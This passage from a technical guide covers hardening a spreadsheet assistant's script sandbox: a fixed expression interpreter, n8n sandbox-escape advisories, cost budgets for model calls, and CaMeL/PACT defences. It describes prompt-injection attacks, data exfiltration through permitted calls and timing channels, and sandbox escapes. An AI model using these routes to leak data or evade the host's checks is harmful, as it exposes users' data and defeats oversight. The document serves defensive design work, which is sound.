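const keep = new Function("row", "return " + spec.filter);
```

Both strings are plain data and would pass a type and length check, but the `Function` constructor turns whatever they contain into host code. That code has the same access as a script run with `eval` and can bypass the dispatcher. The host saves the spec with the document, so the same text would run again in the browser of every colleague who opened it.

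The host can guard against this mistake by leaving `'unsafe-eval'` out of its own page's Content Security Policy. The browser then refuses to compile text into code anywhere on the page, including inside libraries. (The sandbox frame still needs that permission, so its page must then come from a separate address with its own policy.)

### Expressions as lists

A *fixed interpreter* is host code, written in advance, that carries out a spec using a closed set of operations. The script sends each expression as a tree of nested lists. The first item in a list names an operation, and the rest are its arguments. Six operations are enough for this chart:

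```ts
type Expr =
  | ["literal", number | string | boolean]
  | ["field", "region" | "revenue" | "rating"]
  | ["add" | "multiply" | "and", Expr, Expr]
  | ["compare", "<" | "<=" | "=" | ">=" | ">", Expr, Expr];
```

In this grammar, the two expressions become:

```js
const filter = ["and",
  ["compare", "<=", ["field", "rating"],  ["literal", 2]],
  ["compare", ">=", ["field", "revenue"], ["literal", 1000]]];
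const y = ["multiply", ["field", "revenue"], ["literal", 1.2]];
```

The host processes the spec with two functions, `check` and `evaluate`, which total 30 lines. `check` runs when the spec arrives and returns the type of value an expression will produce. `evaluate` runs once per row.

```js
const chartColumns = new Map([["region", "string"], ["revenue", "number"], ["rating", "number"]]);
const tests = new Map([
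  ["<",  (a, b) => a < b],  ["<=", (a, b) => a <= b], ["=", (a, b) => a === b],
  [">=", (a, b) => a >= b], [">",  (a, b) => a > b]
]);

function check(node, size, depth = 1) {
  if (depth > 8 || ++size.nodes > 50) throw new Refusal("expression too large");
  if (!Array.isArray(node)) throw new Refusal("expected a list");
  const [op, a, b, c] = node;
  const type = child => check(child, size, depth + 1);
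  const both = wanted => node.length === 3 && type(a) === wanted && type(b) === wanted;
  let result;
  switch (op) {
    case "literal":  result = node.length === 2 && a !== null && isCell(a) && typeof a; break;
    case "field":    result = node.length === 2 && chartColumns.get(a); break;
    case "add":
    case "multiply": result = both("number") && "number"; break;
    case "and":      result = both("boolean") && "boolean"; break;
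    case "compare":  result = node.length === 4 && tests.has(a) && type(b) === type(c) && "boolean"; break;
    default:         throw new Refusal("unknown operator");
  }
  if (!result) throw new Refusal("wrong arguments");
  return result;
}

function evaluate(node, row) {
  const [op, a, b, c] = node;
  switch (op) {
    case "literal":  return a;
    case "field":    return row[a];
    case "add":      return evaluate(a, row) + evaluate(b, row);
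    case "multiply": return evaluate(a, row) * evaluate(b, row);
    case "and":      return evaluate(a, row) && evaluate(b, row);
    case "compare":  return tests.get(a)(evaluate(b, row), evaluate(c, row));
  }
}
```

The host compares each operation name with six fixed strings and never uses it to look anything up, so a name such as `constructor` has no special effect. Column names are used to look up properties, in `row[a]`, which is safe only after `check` has found the name in `chartColumns`. The host must therefore check every expression before evaluating it, and it should recheck a saved spec each time it loads one.

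The grammar has no loops, variables or function definitions, so an expression can't run forever. The interpreter visits each node (a list in the tree) at most once per row. With limits of 50 nodes and 10,000 rows, that is at most 500,000 visits, which should take a fraction of a second. The depth limit of 8 adds little while the node limit is 50, but it would matter if someone raised the node limit to many thousands, because deep nesting could then exhaust the call stack.

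Nested lists are tedious to write, but the sandbox can provide small helpers such as `const field = name => ["field", name]`. The host doesn't have to trust these helpers, because it receives only the lists they produce and checks them.

### Drawing one chart

The next function checks a spec and adds up the bars:

```js
function chartTotals({ filter, x, y }, rows) {
  const size = { nodes: 0 };
  if (chartColumns.get(x) !== "string" || check(filter, size) !== "boolean"
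      || check(y, size) !== "number" || rows.length > 10_000) throw new Refusal("invalid chart");
  const totals = new Map();
  for (const row of rows) {
    if (!evaluate(filter, row)) continue;
    totals.set(row[x], (totals.get(row[x]) ?? 0) + evaluate(y, row));
  }
  return totals;
}
```

The filter has seven nodes and the formula three, and both count towards the same limit of 50. Here is what happens to three customers:

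| Region | Rating | Revenue | Filter | Added to the bar | Nodes visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2 | 5,000 | true | 5,000 × 1.2 = 6,000 | 7 + 3 = 10 |
| South | 4 | 8,000 | false at the first comparison | nothing | 4 |
| North | 1 | 600 | false at the second comparison | nothing | 7 |

JavaScript's `&&` skips its second operand when the first is false, so a happy customer requires only four visits. If 30 of the 200 customers are unhappy and 25 of those have revenue of at least 1,000, the chart requires 170 × 4 + 30 × 7 + 25 × 3 = 965 visits. The maximum for this spec is 200 × 10 = 2,000.

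Some cells may contain bad data. A revenue of "n/a" fails the comparison with 1,000, so this chart would omit that customer without warning. If the filter didn't test revenue, the same cell would turn its region's total into `NaN`. The host therefore removes rows with a blank or the wrong type in these columns before calling `chartTotals`, and tells the user how many it removed.

Suppose the model writes `["power", ["field", "revenue"], ["literal", 2]]` to square the revenue. `check` reaches its `default` line and throws a `Refusal` before `evaluate` reads any rows. The dispatcher logs the refused call, and any existing chart stays unchanged. The error message can list the six permitted operations because its text comes entirely from the host.

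A spec can also use data that the script isn't allowed to read. `readRows` gives the script only the region, rating and comment columns, but the chart can show revenue because `drawChart` returns nothing. The host's reply must therefore not depend on what the cells contain. If the host reported "no matching rows", a script could test whether any customer in the North had revenue above some threshold, then repeat the call with different thresholds. Twenty calls would be enough to find the region's highest revenue to the nearest whole number, for any figure up to a million.

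Since the chart remains in the document after the run ends, the run's permissions can't protect it either. The host has to check the viewer's permissions each time it redraws the chart. Otherwise, a colleague with no access to the customer table could open the document and read the table's revenue totals from the chart.

### Fixed vocabularies in charts and interfaces

Vega, a charting language for the web, includes both an interpreter and a code generator, so the two are easy to compare. Its specs contain expressions written in a subset of JavaScript. By default, Vega parses each expression, restricts which names and functions it may use, and generates JavaScript, which the `Function` constructor then compiles. Since version 5.13.0, a host can instead have Vega keep the parsed tree and evaluate it one operation at a time, which works on pages that forbid `eval`. Vega's *Expression Interpreter*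 reports an average slowdown of about 10% for loading and first evaluating a chart. The slowdown may be greater for interactive updates, which evaluate more expressions and benefit more from code that is already compiled, though a bar chart of 200 rows would hardly be affected.

In Vega 5.30.0 and earlier, expressions could call JavaScript functions that Vega was never meant to support. According to a record published by the security company Intruder, this flaw did not affect people who used the interpreter. A host that draws charts with Vega should switch the interpreter on. It should also build the full Vega spec itself from the small chart spec, because a script that could supply the full spec could include expressions and web addresses to load data from.

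A2UI applies the same idea to whole screens. Google's *Introducing A2UI* (2025) explains that an agent sends JSON naming components such as cards and buttons, and the application draws them from its own catalog of approved ones. The basic catalog for version 0.9 has 18 components and 14 functions (A2UI, 2025), and an application can replace it with its own. If a message fails validation, the model gets the path to the faulty field and a one-sentence reason, so it can try again. The chart interpreter could return similar paths, such as `/filter/1`, because they contain nothing the script wrote.

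The first stable version of A2UI came out in November 2026. *A2UI 1.0* (Motwani, 2026) lists Atlassian, Bloomberg and ByteDance among the companies building with it. The server fills in the data, so sensitive values never enter the model, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (*谷歌AI新协议正式发布，字节跳动已提前布局*, 2026). The chart's `field` operation works similarly, since the spec contains the word `revenue` but none of the figures.

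The two systems need to handle errors differently. A2UI's *v1.0 A2A Extension* instructs a receiver to report an invalid message, skip it and process the rest of the list. This suits a screen, where the remaining cards are still useful if one is missing. The spreadsheet rejects the whole spec if any part is invalid, because a chart that lost its filter would show the revenue of all 200 customers as revenue from unhappy ones. A2UI also sends components as a flat list in which each refers to its children by ID. A faulty list could make a component its own ancestor, so a renderer has to check for such loops, which can't occur in nested JSON.

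Shopify, an e-commerce platform, runs each outside developer's extension in a sandbox, where the extension builds an interface tree from a fixed set of components. The extension sends the tree over a `MessageChannel`, and the host draws it with its own components, which have versions for the web, Android and iOS. The library that handles this has been called Remote DOM since April 2024. In its npm package *@remote-dom/core*, a developer declares which properties, events and methods of each element may cross to the host. Because those declarations are inside the sandbox, a hostile script could bypass them and post its own messages. The host protects itself with its own table, which matches element names to components.

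Remote DOM also lets the host call event listeners in the sandbox, so clicking a button can run the extension's code. This requires a running sandbox, but a saved chart has to work without one.

Cap'n Web, Cloudflare's RPC library, can create a spec from what looks like ordinary code. In Cloudflare's example, a client requests a list of friends and, before the list arrives, calls `map()` on it with a callback that fetches each friend's photo. According to Cloudflare, the library runs the callback once on the client, with a placeholder instead of a friend, and records the calls it makes. It then sends the server this recording, rather than the callback itself, as a list of instructions to carry out for every friend. The instructions use the same message format as ordinary Cap'n Web calls, and their language is deliberately too limited to express arbitrary programs.

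This would be a pleasant way for a model to write specs, but the chart would still need its operators, because a test such as `row.rating <= 2` would run only once, during the recording, on a placeholder that has no rating. The instruction language is small, but its instructions can call any method the server exposes to the client, while the chart grammar can't call methods at all. If `askModel` were exposed, a single message could make 200 paid calls, one for each row.

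### Filtered code in n8n

Some applications accept a string of code, filter out the dangerous parts and run the rest in their own process. n8n, an open-source platform for automating workflows, did this with the JavaScript expressions users write to fill in settings, such as `{{ $json.user.email }}`. Between December 2025 and September 2026, at least seven security advisories reported ways around its protections.

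*CVE-2025-68613*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, explains that n8n did not sufficiently isolate expressions from the underlying runtime, so a logged-in user could run arbitrary code with the privileges of the n8n process. n8n's patch restricted expressions further. n8n's *Security Advisory* then disclosed additional exploits and another patch, and on 25 February 2026 OSV's *GHSA-vpcf-gvg4-6qwr* recorded still more exploits, with a severity of 9.9 out of 10. In March, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the original flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited.

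Two more advisories followed on 22 July. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65591* (2026) describes a way to bypass the filter on property names that an expression computes at runtime. GitLab's *GHSA-gv7g-jm28-cr3m* (2026) covers an escape that used arrow functions. Researchers at Security Joes found it while probing one of the February fixes, according to The Hacker News (2026). The last two advisories appeared on 8 September. In Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86076* (2026), the filtered code could replace the filter. In Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86083* (2026), n8n generated source code using a built-in function that an expression could alter.

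The common mistake was to rely on a filter to separate outside code from the application. JavaScript has many routes to the same function, and a filter has to block all of them, including those that later versions of the language introduce. In n8n, an attacker needed an account with permission to edit workflows. In the spreadsheet, any script that could put code in a chart would already have equivalent access.

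n8n's eventual fix was isolation. According to n8n's *Expression engine*, since version 2.35.0 the server by default runs expressions in a separate V8 isolate, with a limit of 5 seconds per evaluation and 128 MiB of memory per sandbox. n8n plans to deprecate the old engine, although its editor still uses it by default to preview results in the browser. Inside the isolate, n8n keeps the filters as a second layer, which is a sensible use for them. Isolation suits n8n, because its customers' existing workflows depend on JavaScript. The spreadsheet's charts have no such history, and their host can avoid running outside code altogether.

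### How a small grammar grows

One objection is that a spec format rarely stays small. Users ask for another function, then conditions, then variables, until the host's developers are maintaining a programming language they didn't plan to design. A2UI has grown quickly in this direction. Four months after the launch, Google's *A2UI v0.9* (2026) announced functions that each application can define. Version 0.9 also has `formatString`, which takes text written in a small language with nested function calls, so every renderer needs a parser for it. Version 1.0 added function calls in both directions, which, as 凤凰网科技 reports, let a flight picker check for free seats on the spot.

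Growth is harmless as long as the limits hold, but a single operation can break them. A2UI includes a `regex` function that tests text against a pattern supplied by the agent. With the matching method that browsers normally use, some short patterns take exponentially longer as the text grows, so counting nodes would not usefully limit the work. Adding variables and text joining to the chart grammar would cause a similar problem. A spec could name a piece of text and join it to itself, and 30 such steps would make the text about a billion times longer.

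### Fields that need their own checks

Restricted operations can still take harmful values, and URLs are the clearest example. If a spec can include an image by URL, the browser requests that URL when it draws the chart, and the URL can contain customer data. `drawChart` would then make an outbound request, although nobody reviewed it as a function that does. A2UI's basic catalog has images, videos and audio players that load from URLs, and a function that opens a web page, so an application that adopts it has to decide which URLs to allow. The spreadsheet's chart spec has no URL field. If users want a company logo on their charts, the spec can contain a label such as `"small-logo"`, which the host matches to an image it already has.

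A chart title can deceive the person reading it even if the host displays it with `textContent`, which stops it from acting as HTML. In the spreadsheet, a chart could have the title "Session expired, please email your password to support", and no type check would catch it. The host can reduce the risk by keeping titles short and drawing every chart inside a border that identifies it as the assistant's work. Similarly, A2UI lets a screen show the name and icon of the agent that created it, and the specification makes the coordinating program responsible for setting or checking both, so that a malicious agent can't pose as a trusted one.

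### When to add an operator and when to add a method

A closed vocabulary will also block some reasonable requests. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) proposes that an agent commit in advance to a whole program, which a fixed interpreter runs with `eval` disabled. Because the program can't change once the agent starts reading web pages, a developer can audit it before any untrusted text arrives. The paper acknowledges that a task can't be expressed if the website's trusted functions lack something it needs. It also warns that a program that could call arbitrary sub-agents and execute their output would be as insecure as an ordinary agent.

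A2UI allows interfaces outside its catalog. A2UI's *Build delightful, fast, reliable agentic experiences* describes a range from a ready-made widget, to a screen composed of approved components, to generated code. Developers can also register their own components, including one that wraps other content in an iframe, but they are responsible for the wrapper's security.

The spreadsheet has a simpler way around the grammar's limits, because the script is already a full program. If a user wants the median revenue in each region, the script can calculate it in the sandbox from the data it is allowed to read, then pass the finished bars to `drawChart` as before. The grammar limits only charts that must update after the script ends or that use columns the script can't read.

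When such a chart needs a new operation, the host's developers can add it as an operator if its result depends only on its arguments and its resource use has a known limit. Anything that reads other data, changes something, costs money or sends data out should be a method, so that the dispatcher checks and logs every use.

| The chart needs | What to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| revenue minus a fixed fee | nothing | `add` accepts a negative number |
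| customers who meet either of two conditions | add an operator, `or` | the result depends only on its arguments |
| regions whose names contain "North" | add an operator, `contains` | searching one short text for another has a limited cost |
| regions whose names match any pattern | refuse, and suggest `contains` | some patterns take exponential time |
| revenue in euros | use a method, `getExchangeRate` | the rate comes from an outside service |
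| complaints sorted by theme | use a method, `askModel` | every use costs money |

For the chart in euros, the script calls `getExchangeRate` once and inserts the result into the formula as a literal, so the chart keeps using that day's rate. If the rate has to stay current, the host can calculate a `revenueEur` column and add it to `chartColumns`.

Removing an operator is much harder than adding one, because every saved chart that uses it would stop working. It therefore makes sense to add an operator only after the log of refused calls shows that several users need it.

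## Keeping paid and outbound calls under host configuration

Two of the spreadsheet's methods, `askModel` and `sendReport`, are *outbound calls*, because they can send data outside the application. `askModel` sends every prompt to the company that runs the model. It is also a *paid call*, because the host pays for each use. The dispatcher determines whether a run may make these calls. The harm a permitted call can do depends on which parts of it the script controls.

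### What the script chooses and what the host fixes

The script should specify the task, and the host's configuration should fix everything else: the provider, the model, the credentials, the destination and the limits. In rst0070's design, a hook that needs a summary calls `llm.run` with a prompt and nothing more. The spreadsheet's `askModel` works the same way:

```js
await host.askModel({ prompt });                                    // what the spreadsheet offers
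await host.askModel({ prompt, endpoint, key, model, maxTokens });   // a mistake
```

A developer can drift into the second version by passing the script's arguments straight to the provider's library, which accepts all of these fields. Each one gives something away:

| Argument | What a hostile or careless script could do with it |
|---|---|
| `endpoint` | send the prompt, and perhaps the host's key, to any server |
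| `key` | send customer data to somebody else's account with the provider |
| `model` | choose the most expensive model on offer |
| `maxTokens` | remove the limit on what one call can cost |

simonw (2024) published an extreme case in *Improving API Requests from Sandboxed Iframe*, a chat transcript about an experiment. A sandboxed frame posts a URL and an HTTP method to its parent page, which makes the request and posts back the reply. This does no harm when the developer also wrote the code in the frame. In the spreadsheet, a script could name one of the application's own addresses, and the browser would send the request with the user's cookies.

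Free calls need the same scrutiny. TanStack's *Tools* documents a library that lets sandboxed agents call functions on a developer's server. One function in the documentation returns a user's to-do list. The agent passes the `userId`, so an agent working for one user could request another user's list. The host should fill in the ID itself, as it does for `readRows`.

Some tasks need a better model than others. The host can accept a label such as `quality: "careful"` and map it to a second model with its own limits. The script can then choose only among models whose cost the host's developers have already worked out.

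### A ceiling on the cost of a run

Model providers usually charge separately for the tokens they receive and the tokens they generate. If the host caps both, it can calculate the most that one call can cost:

maximum cost = input cap × input price + output cap × output price

At illustrative prices of $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, a call capped at 4,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs at most $0.008 + $0.012 = $0.02. A run with a $0.50 budget can therefore make at least 25 calls.

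The complaint report needs only one `askModel` call. A less efficient script that called it separately for each of the 200 customers could cost $4, and the cost of a script that called it in an endless loop would have no limit. The output cap matters most because output is more expensive than input. If the model could write 100,000 tokens, a single call could cost $1.20 in output alone, more than twice the run's budget.

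Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, documents 63 confirmed incidents of overspending across 21 agent frameworks and related projects, and warns that one retry loop can cost thousands of dollars before anyone notices. The incidents come from public GitHub issues that Khan selected because they described such failures, so they show that the problem recurs but not how common it is.

The formula holds only if the caps cover everything the provider bills. The input cap has to include any instructions the host adds to the prompt. If the provider's library retries a failed request twice without reporting the retries to the host, one call can cost up to $0.06. Khan also warns that some reasoning models produce hidden reasoning that is billed but not limited by the output cap. For those models, the formula gives no ceiling unless the provider supplies a separate limit.

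The host needs spending limits per user and per day as well as per run, because a budget of $0.50 per run still allows $5,000 of spending a day at 10,000 runs. A spending limit on the provider's account adds protection if the host miscalculates.

### Reserving the maximum before each call

The host can't determine the exact cost of a call until the reply arrives, but it can stay within the budget by subtracting the maximum cost beforehand and refunding the difference afterwards.

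```js
const model = {                              // host configuration
  name: "summary-model", inputCap: 4_000, outputCap: 1_000,
  inputPrice: 2, outputPrice: 12             // millionths of a dollar per token
};
const costOf = (input, output) => input * model.inputPrice + output * model.outputPrice;
const maxCost = costOf(model.inputCap, model.outputCap);       // 20,000, or $0.02

async function askModel(run, { prompt }) {
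  if (countTokens(prompt) > model.inputCap) throw new Refusal("prompt too long");
  if (!(run.budget >= maxCost)) throw new Refusal("budget used up");
  run.budget -= maxCost;                                       // reserve
  const reply = await callProvider(model, prompt);             // adds the address and key
  run.budget += maxCost - costOf(reply.inputTokens, reply.outputTokens);   // refund
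  return reply.text;
}
```

This function belongs on the spreadsheet's server, because a user can inspect and change anything in the page, including a key or a budget.

Each run starts with a budget of 500,000 millionths of a dollar, or $0.50. The host reserves $0.02 for the complaint report, which leaves $0.48. The prompt is about 1,200 tokens. If the answer is 200 tokens, the call costs $0.0024 for the prompt and $0.0024 for the answer, or $0.0048 in total. The host then refunds $0.0152, which brings the budget to $0.4952. At $0.0048 per call, the run could make 101 calls before its budget fell below $0.02.

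The dispatcher's `hasBudget` check can't replace the reservation because it reads the budget without reserving any of it, so overlapping calls could all pass. A counter this simple is otherwise good enough. In Khan's single-agent tests, a four-line counter and Khan's own library of more than 1,000 lines each stayed within the cap in all 30 runs.

If a request fails partway, `callProvider` throws an error and the refund never happens. This is deliberate, because the provider may have billed for a reply that got lost. *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026) applied the same rule to 221 requests, six of which had no confirmed charge. The money held for those six was about $0.24, twice the total cost of the other 215. Generous reservations can also block work that the budget might have covered. In the same paper, one task never started because its reservation of about $0.04 exceeded the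 $0.025 available.

Khan compared ways to bring reservations closer to the actual cost of a call. Estimating from the length of the text reserved four to six times that cost, and adapting the estimate to earlier calls lowered the median to 2.11 times. Counting tokens with the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, brought the ratio close to 1 but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. The spreadsheet's flat $0.02 reservation is about four times the cost of the example call, but the excess hardly matters with a $0.50 budget.

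The test is written as `!(run.budget >= maxCost)` to handle replies that lack token counts. Such a reply makes the refund, and then the budget, `NaN` (JavaScript's "not a number"). Any comparison with `NaN` is false, so the host refuses further paid calls. With `run.budget < maxCost`, the same reply would remove the limit. *Concordat* (2026), which describes a library for controlling agents, reports a similar bug. Version 0.0.3 of the library let an agent increase its own budget by transferring a negative amount to another agent. Version 0.0.4 fixed this.

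*Concordat* also caps the next response at the remaining tokens when little money is left. If the spreadsheet's run had $0.014 left, the host could reserve $0.008 for the input and use the other $0.006 for up to 500 output tokens. The answer might stop mid-sentence, so the host would have to tell the script that it was incomplete.

A common alternative is a circuit breaker, which adds up past charges and stops further calls once the total crosses a threshold. *Persistent Billable State* (2026), which tests one, notes that the breaker doesn't cap the cost of the call that crosses the threshold. If calls cost at most $0.02 each and run one at a time, the overshoot is at most $0.02 and a breaker is adequate. The overshoot becomes serious when single calls are expensive or many run at once.

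### How much a permitted call can carry out

A spending budget does not limit what information a call can send out. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that if a sandbox permits email, an injected prompt can still send sensitive data out in a plausible message. The example tool `sendEmail` in Cloudflare's Codemode documentation accepts free text for the recipient, subject and body, so a script can send anything it has read to any address in one call.

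`askModel` also takes free text. The full customer table is 12,000 tokens, so three prompts could hold all of it, and the host couldn't easily tell them from legitimate prompts, which also contain customer comments. The host instead protects the data by returning only three columns from `readRows` and by fixing the provider and key, so the text goes to a company the operator has already decided to trust with it.

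For `sendReport`, the host can remove free text altogether:

```ts
sendReport(a: { templateId: string; recipientId: string }): Promise<void>;
```

The host writes the templates, fills them in and keeps the list of recipients. With 8 templates and 4 recipients, a script can make 8 × 4 = 32 different calls, so each call can convey log₂ 32 = 5 bits. The 200 email addresses total 5,000 characters, or 40,000 bits at 8 bits per character. Even if a script had them, it would need 8,000 calls to send them through these arguments.

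A script can signal to a recipient through how often it makes a call, as well as through the call's arguments. Tallam and Miller give the example of a loop that sends one harmless request for each unit of a secret number, so anyone with the access log can recover the number by counting the requests. The timing of a report can add almost 5 bits if the recipient can tell in which second of a 30-second run it was sent. The host should therefore limit reports to one per run and a few per user per day. The daily limit matters because small leaks add up when an attacker can cause repeated runs.

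Five bits can still be too many if the secret is small. Whether a particular customer is about to cancel, for example, takes only one bit. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) discuss FIDES, a defence that can optionally let values from a small set, such as true or false, pass its checks because they can carry so little information. Garby and colleagues object that, in any given run, nobody can tell whether such a value is harmless or a leak. For the spreadsheet, the risk depends mainly on who receives the reports. An attacker who can't read the sales team's mail learns nothing from a signal sent there.

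### When harmless methods combine

The 5-bit figure assumes that no script can influence the contents of a template. Suppose one of the eight templates attaches the `Summary` sheet. A script can write text to that sheet with `writeCells`, whose arguments may be up to 200,000 characters long, and then call `sendReport` with two IDs. The arguments of `sendReport` still convey only 5 bits, but the email can include nearly 200,000 characters written by the script.

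The two calls don't have to come from the same run. A script could fill the sheet on Monday, and a scheduled report could mail it on Friday. A reviewer therefore has to list every place where scripts can write and then find everything that reads from it, including features that have nothing to do with the assistant. In the spreadsheet, four paths need attention:

| Path | What can leave | What the host should do |
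|---|---|---|
| `readRows` → `askModel` | customer comments, to the model's provider | fix the provider and return only the necessary columns |
| `readRows` → `writeCells` → `sendReport` | any text the script has read | keep script-written cells out of automatic reports |
| `askModel` → `writeCells` → `sendReport` | a false message that a planted comment led the model to write | show the user the text before it goes out |
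| `drawChart` → `sendReport` | revenue totals that the script itself can't read | check the recipient's rights before sending |

The last path is easy to miss. The host checks each viewer's permissions when it redraws a chart on screen, but nobody checks them again once the chart is an image in an email.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) includes such combinations in its threat model, in which an attacker leads a model through several actions that each look plausible. To counter this, it separates permission to perform an operation from permission to send particular data to a particular recipient. The host keeps the registry of destinations and labels data by sensitivity and origin. When sensitive data needs a person's approval to leave, the approval covers one exact message to one destination and expires once the message is sent.

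In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) treats text that was stored only as data as untrusted input again once a later workflow can act on it, for example by sending it. Fields such as the recipient and the approval have stricter rules than the message body, so a copied comment containing the word "approved" can't serve as an approval. In 400 coding episodes with the prototype, agents safely completed 231 tasks, and Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised action getting through.

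The spreadsheet can apply both ideas with two kinds of template. A `complaints-by-region` report, which the host counts directly from the customer table, can go out automatically because scripts can't write to that table. The user in the running example also wants the main complaints, which exist only as text that `askModel` generated and the script copied to `Summary`. For a template that includes this text, the host shows the user the exact message and recipient, then sends only that version once the user approves it. If a script changes the sheet after approval, the host has to request approval again.

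Approval works only if the host asks for it rarely. Tallam and Miller warn that people who see too many prompts approve them without reading. They suggest reserving the strictest approval for actions that are irreversible or visible outside the organisation. Emailing a sheet meets both criteria, so it would need the strictest approval.

### Hidden keys and allowed domains

With *credential injection*, the host adds a password or key to a request after the request leaves the sandbox, as `callProvider` does for `askModel`. A script can use an injected key only through the host and only until the run ends, whereas a stolen key works from anywhere until someone revokes it.

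During that time, however, the script can do anything the host will do with the key. Cloudflare's `request` function, for example, lets the script choose the method and path of a request, so the script can delete projects if the host's token allows it. The host must also check that the path starts with a slash before joining it to the server's address. Otherwise, a malformed path could change which server receives the request and the token.

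A narrow method reduces misuse, but a script could still use `askModel` to generate spam or text that violates the provider's terms, and the provider would hold the spreadsheet company responsible. If script calls use a separate key with the fewest rights the provider allows, an operator can revoke that key without shutting down the rest of the product.

Some bridges put their own credential in the sandbox. TanStack, for example, protects its bridge with a random token for each run, which the agent sends with every call. If the bridge has a public address, anyone who obtained the token could presumably call the same functions. A message port avoids this because it has no token to copy.

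Teams that allow some direct network access often restrict it to a list of approved domains, but an approved domain can host both the company's account and an attacker's. If the list includes the model provider's domain, a script can use an attacker's key to send the customer table to the attacker's account at that approved address. File storage, code hosting and chat services have the same problem, since anyone can open an account with them.

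The filter has to look inside each request to tell the two accounts apart, because the account may depend on a key in a header, a folder name in the path or a workspace ID in the body. This is an instance of Varda and colleagues' general objection to filtering HTTP. A host that must allow such requests should remove any credentials the script supplied and add its own. Even then, the company's own account may be able to share a file publicly, so the host has to restrict operations as well as accounts. `askModel` and `sendReport` avoid the problem because the host writes the whole request.

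Network filters can also be flawed, as Smalley (2026) reported of one widely used agent sandbox in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*.

### Tracking where each value came from

A fixed list of recipients doesn't help when the recipient has to come from the data. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Anyone who can edit the notes can replace the address, and the assistant then sends the document to the wrong recipient even though it follows the user's plan.

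CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, handles this by tracking the origin of every value. One model receives only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which can't call any tools, extracts values from the untrusted text. A custom interpreter runs the program and records which values each new value came from. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those origins against a policy. If Bob's address came from the notes, the policy can block the send or require the user's approval first.

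In the spreadsheet, such a policy would treat values like this:

| Value | Where it came from | As message text | As recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"sales-team"` | the user's request | allowed | allowed |
| `themes` | customer comments, through the model | allowed | refused |
| an address found in a comment | customer comments | allowed | refused |

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks with simulated email, banking, chat and travel tools, in which attackers plant instructions in the data. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL originally completed 67% of the tasks.

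Garby and colleagues later reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models, with its policies off and then on. With the policies off, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks with one model and 71% with the other, and 5 of 622 attacks succeeded. With them on, none of 588 attacks succeeded, but it completed only 37.5% of the tasks with either model. Most of the protection on this benchmark therefore came from writing the program before any model read the data. The spreadsheet's assistant has the same protection until it reads a comment or error message.

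In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models in a version of AgentDojo where a coordinating agent delegates work to others. Using CaMeL in every agent, with no policies, cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The older models benefited most, with GPT-4.1's rate falling from 36.1% to 0.5%. None of the attacks worked on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attacks adapted to a model have succeeded against every leading model tested.

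On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the program couldn't add a step when the data turned out to require one.

Every attack that still succeeded in the multi-agent test passed from one agent to another. The first agent put untrusted text in its message to the second, which treated the whole message as instructions from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues stopped these attacks by sending instructions and data separately, and by making the interpreter reject instructions that depended on a tool's output. Any spreadsheet method that passed a script's text to another agent would need the same separation.

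Tracking can also miss information. Suppose a program sets `rich` to true, then sets it to false unless an account balance exceeds a threshold. When the balance is high, the second assignment doesn't run, so `rich` keeps its original "public" label even though its value reveals that the balance exceeds the threshold. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL misses this case, and that inserting an untrusted value into text could make the value count as trusted. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that attacks which falsify data instead of planting instructions succeeded against CaMeL in 23.1% of cases, compared with 49.1% without a defence.

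More precise rules can recover some of the lost tasks. In *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) present PACT, which sets a separate requirement for each argument of a call, so text from a web page may fill the body of an email but not its recipient field. On AgentDojo, with the three models they call the strongest, PACT and CaMeL both blocked every attack, and PACT completed 38% to 46% of the tasks, 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL. Fan and colleagues describe CaMeL as judging each call as a whole, but the policy in Willison's example already checks the recipient separately, so part of the gap may come from how they configured CaMeL's policies.

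PACT also has to track values across calls. When Fan and colleagues turned this tracking off in a controlled test, security fell from 100% to 80%, because untrusted text could lose its label by passing through an intermediate call. Text passing from `writeCells` to `sendReport` could lose its label in the same way. Labelling is also hard to automate. On 20 real tools, PACT's automatic process correctly identified an argument's role 87.1% of the time and a value's origin 77.4% of the time.

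The spreadsheet's bridge can't track individual values, because the script runs in an ordinary JavaScript engine and its arguments arrive as JSON with no record of where they came from. Once `readRows` has returned customer comments, the host can instead treat all text from that run as untrusted and keep that label on any cell the run writes. This coarser rule sometimes marks harmless text, but then the user only has to approve a few more emails. Full tracking needs a special interpreter and carefully written policies. It is worth considering when scripts regularly must take recipients, account numbers or file names from text that outsiders wrote.

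## Running calls one at a time

A budget, or a limit of one report per run, works only if the host has recorded the earlier calls by the time it checks the next one. The example script makes this easy by awaiting each call before making another, but other scripts won't. Docker's documentation of its own Code Mode recommends `await` for calls that depend on each other and `Promise.all` to run independent calls in parallel. A script that labels 200 comments could easily send all 200 `askModel` calls at once.

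### How calls overlap in a single thread

Calls can interfere with each other even though JavaScript never runs two pieces of the host page's code at the same moment. An async function pauses at every `await`, and during the pause the host can start handling the next message. The spreadsheet's dispatcher pauses at the permission check and again while the method does its work, so ten calls can all be half finished at once.

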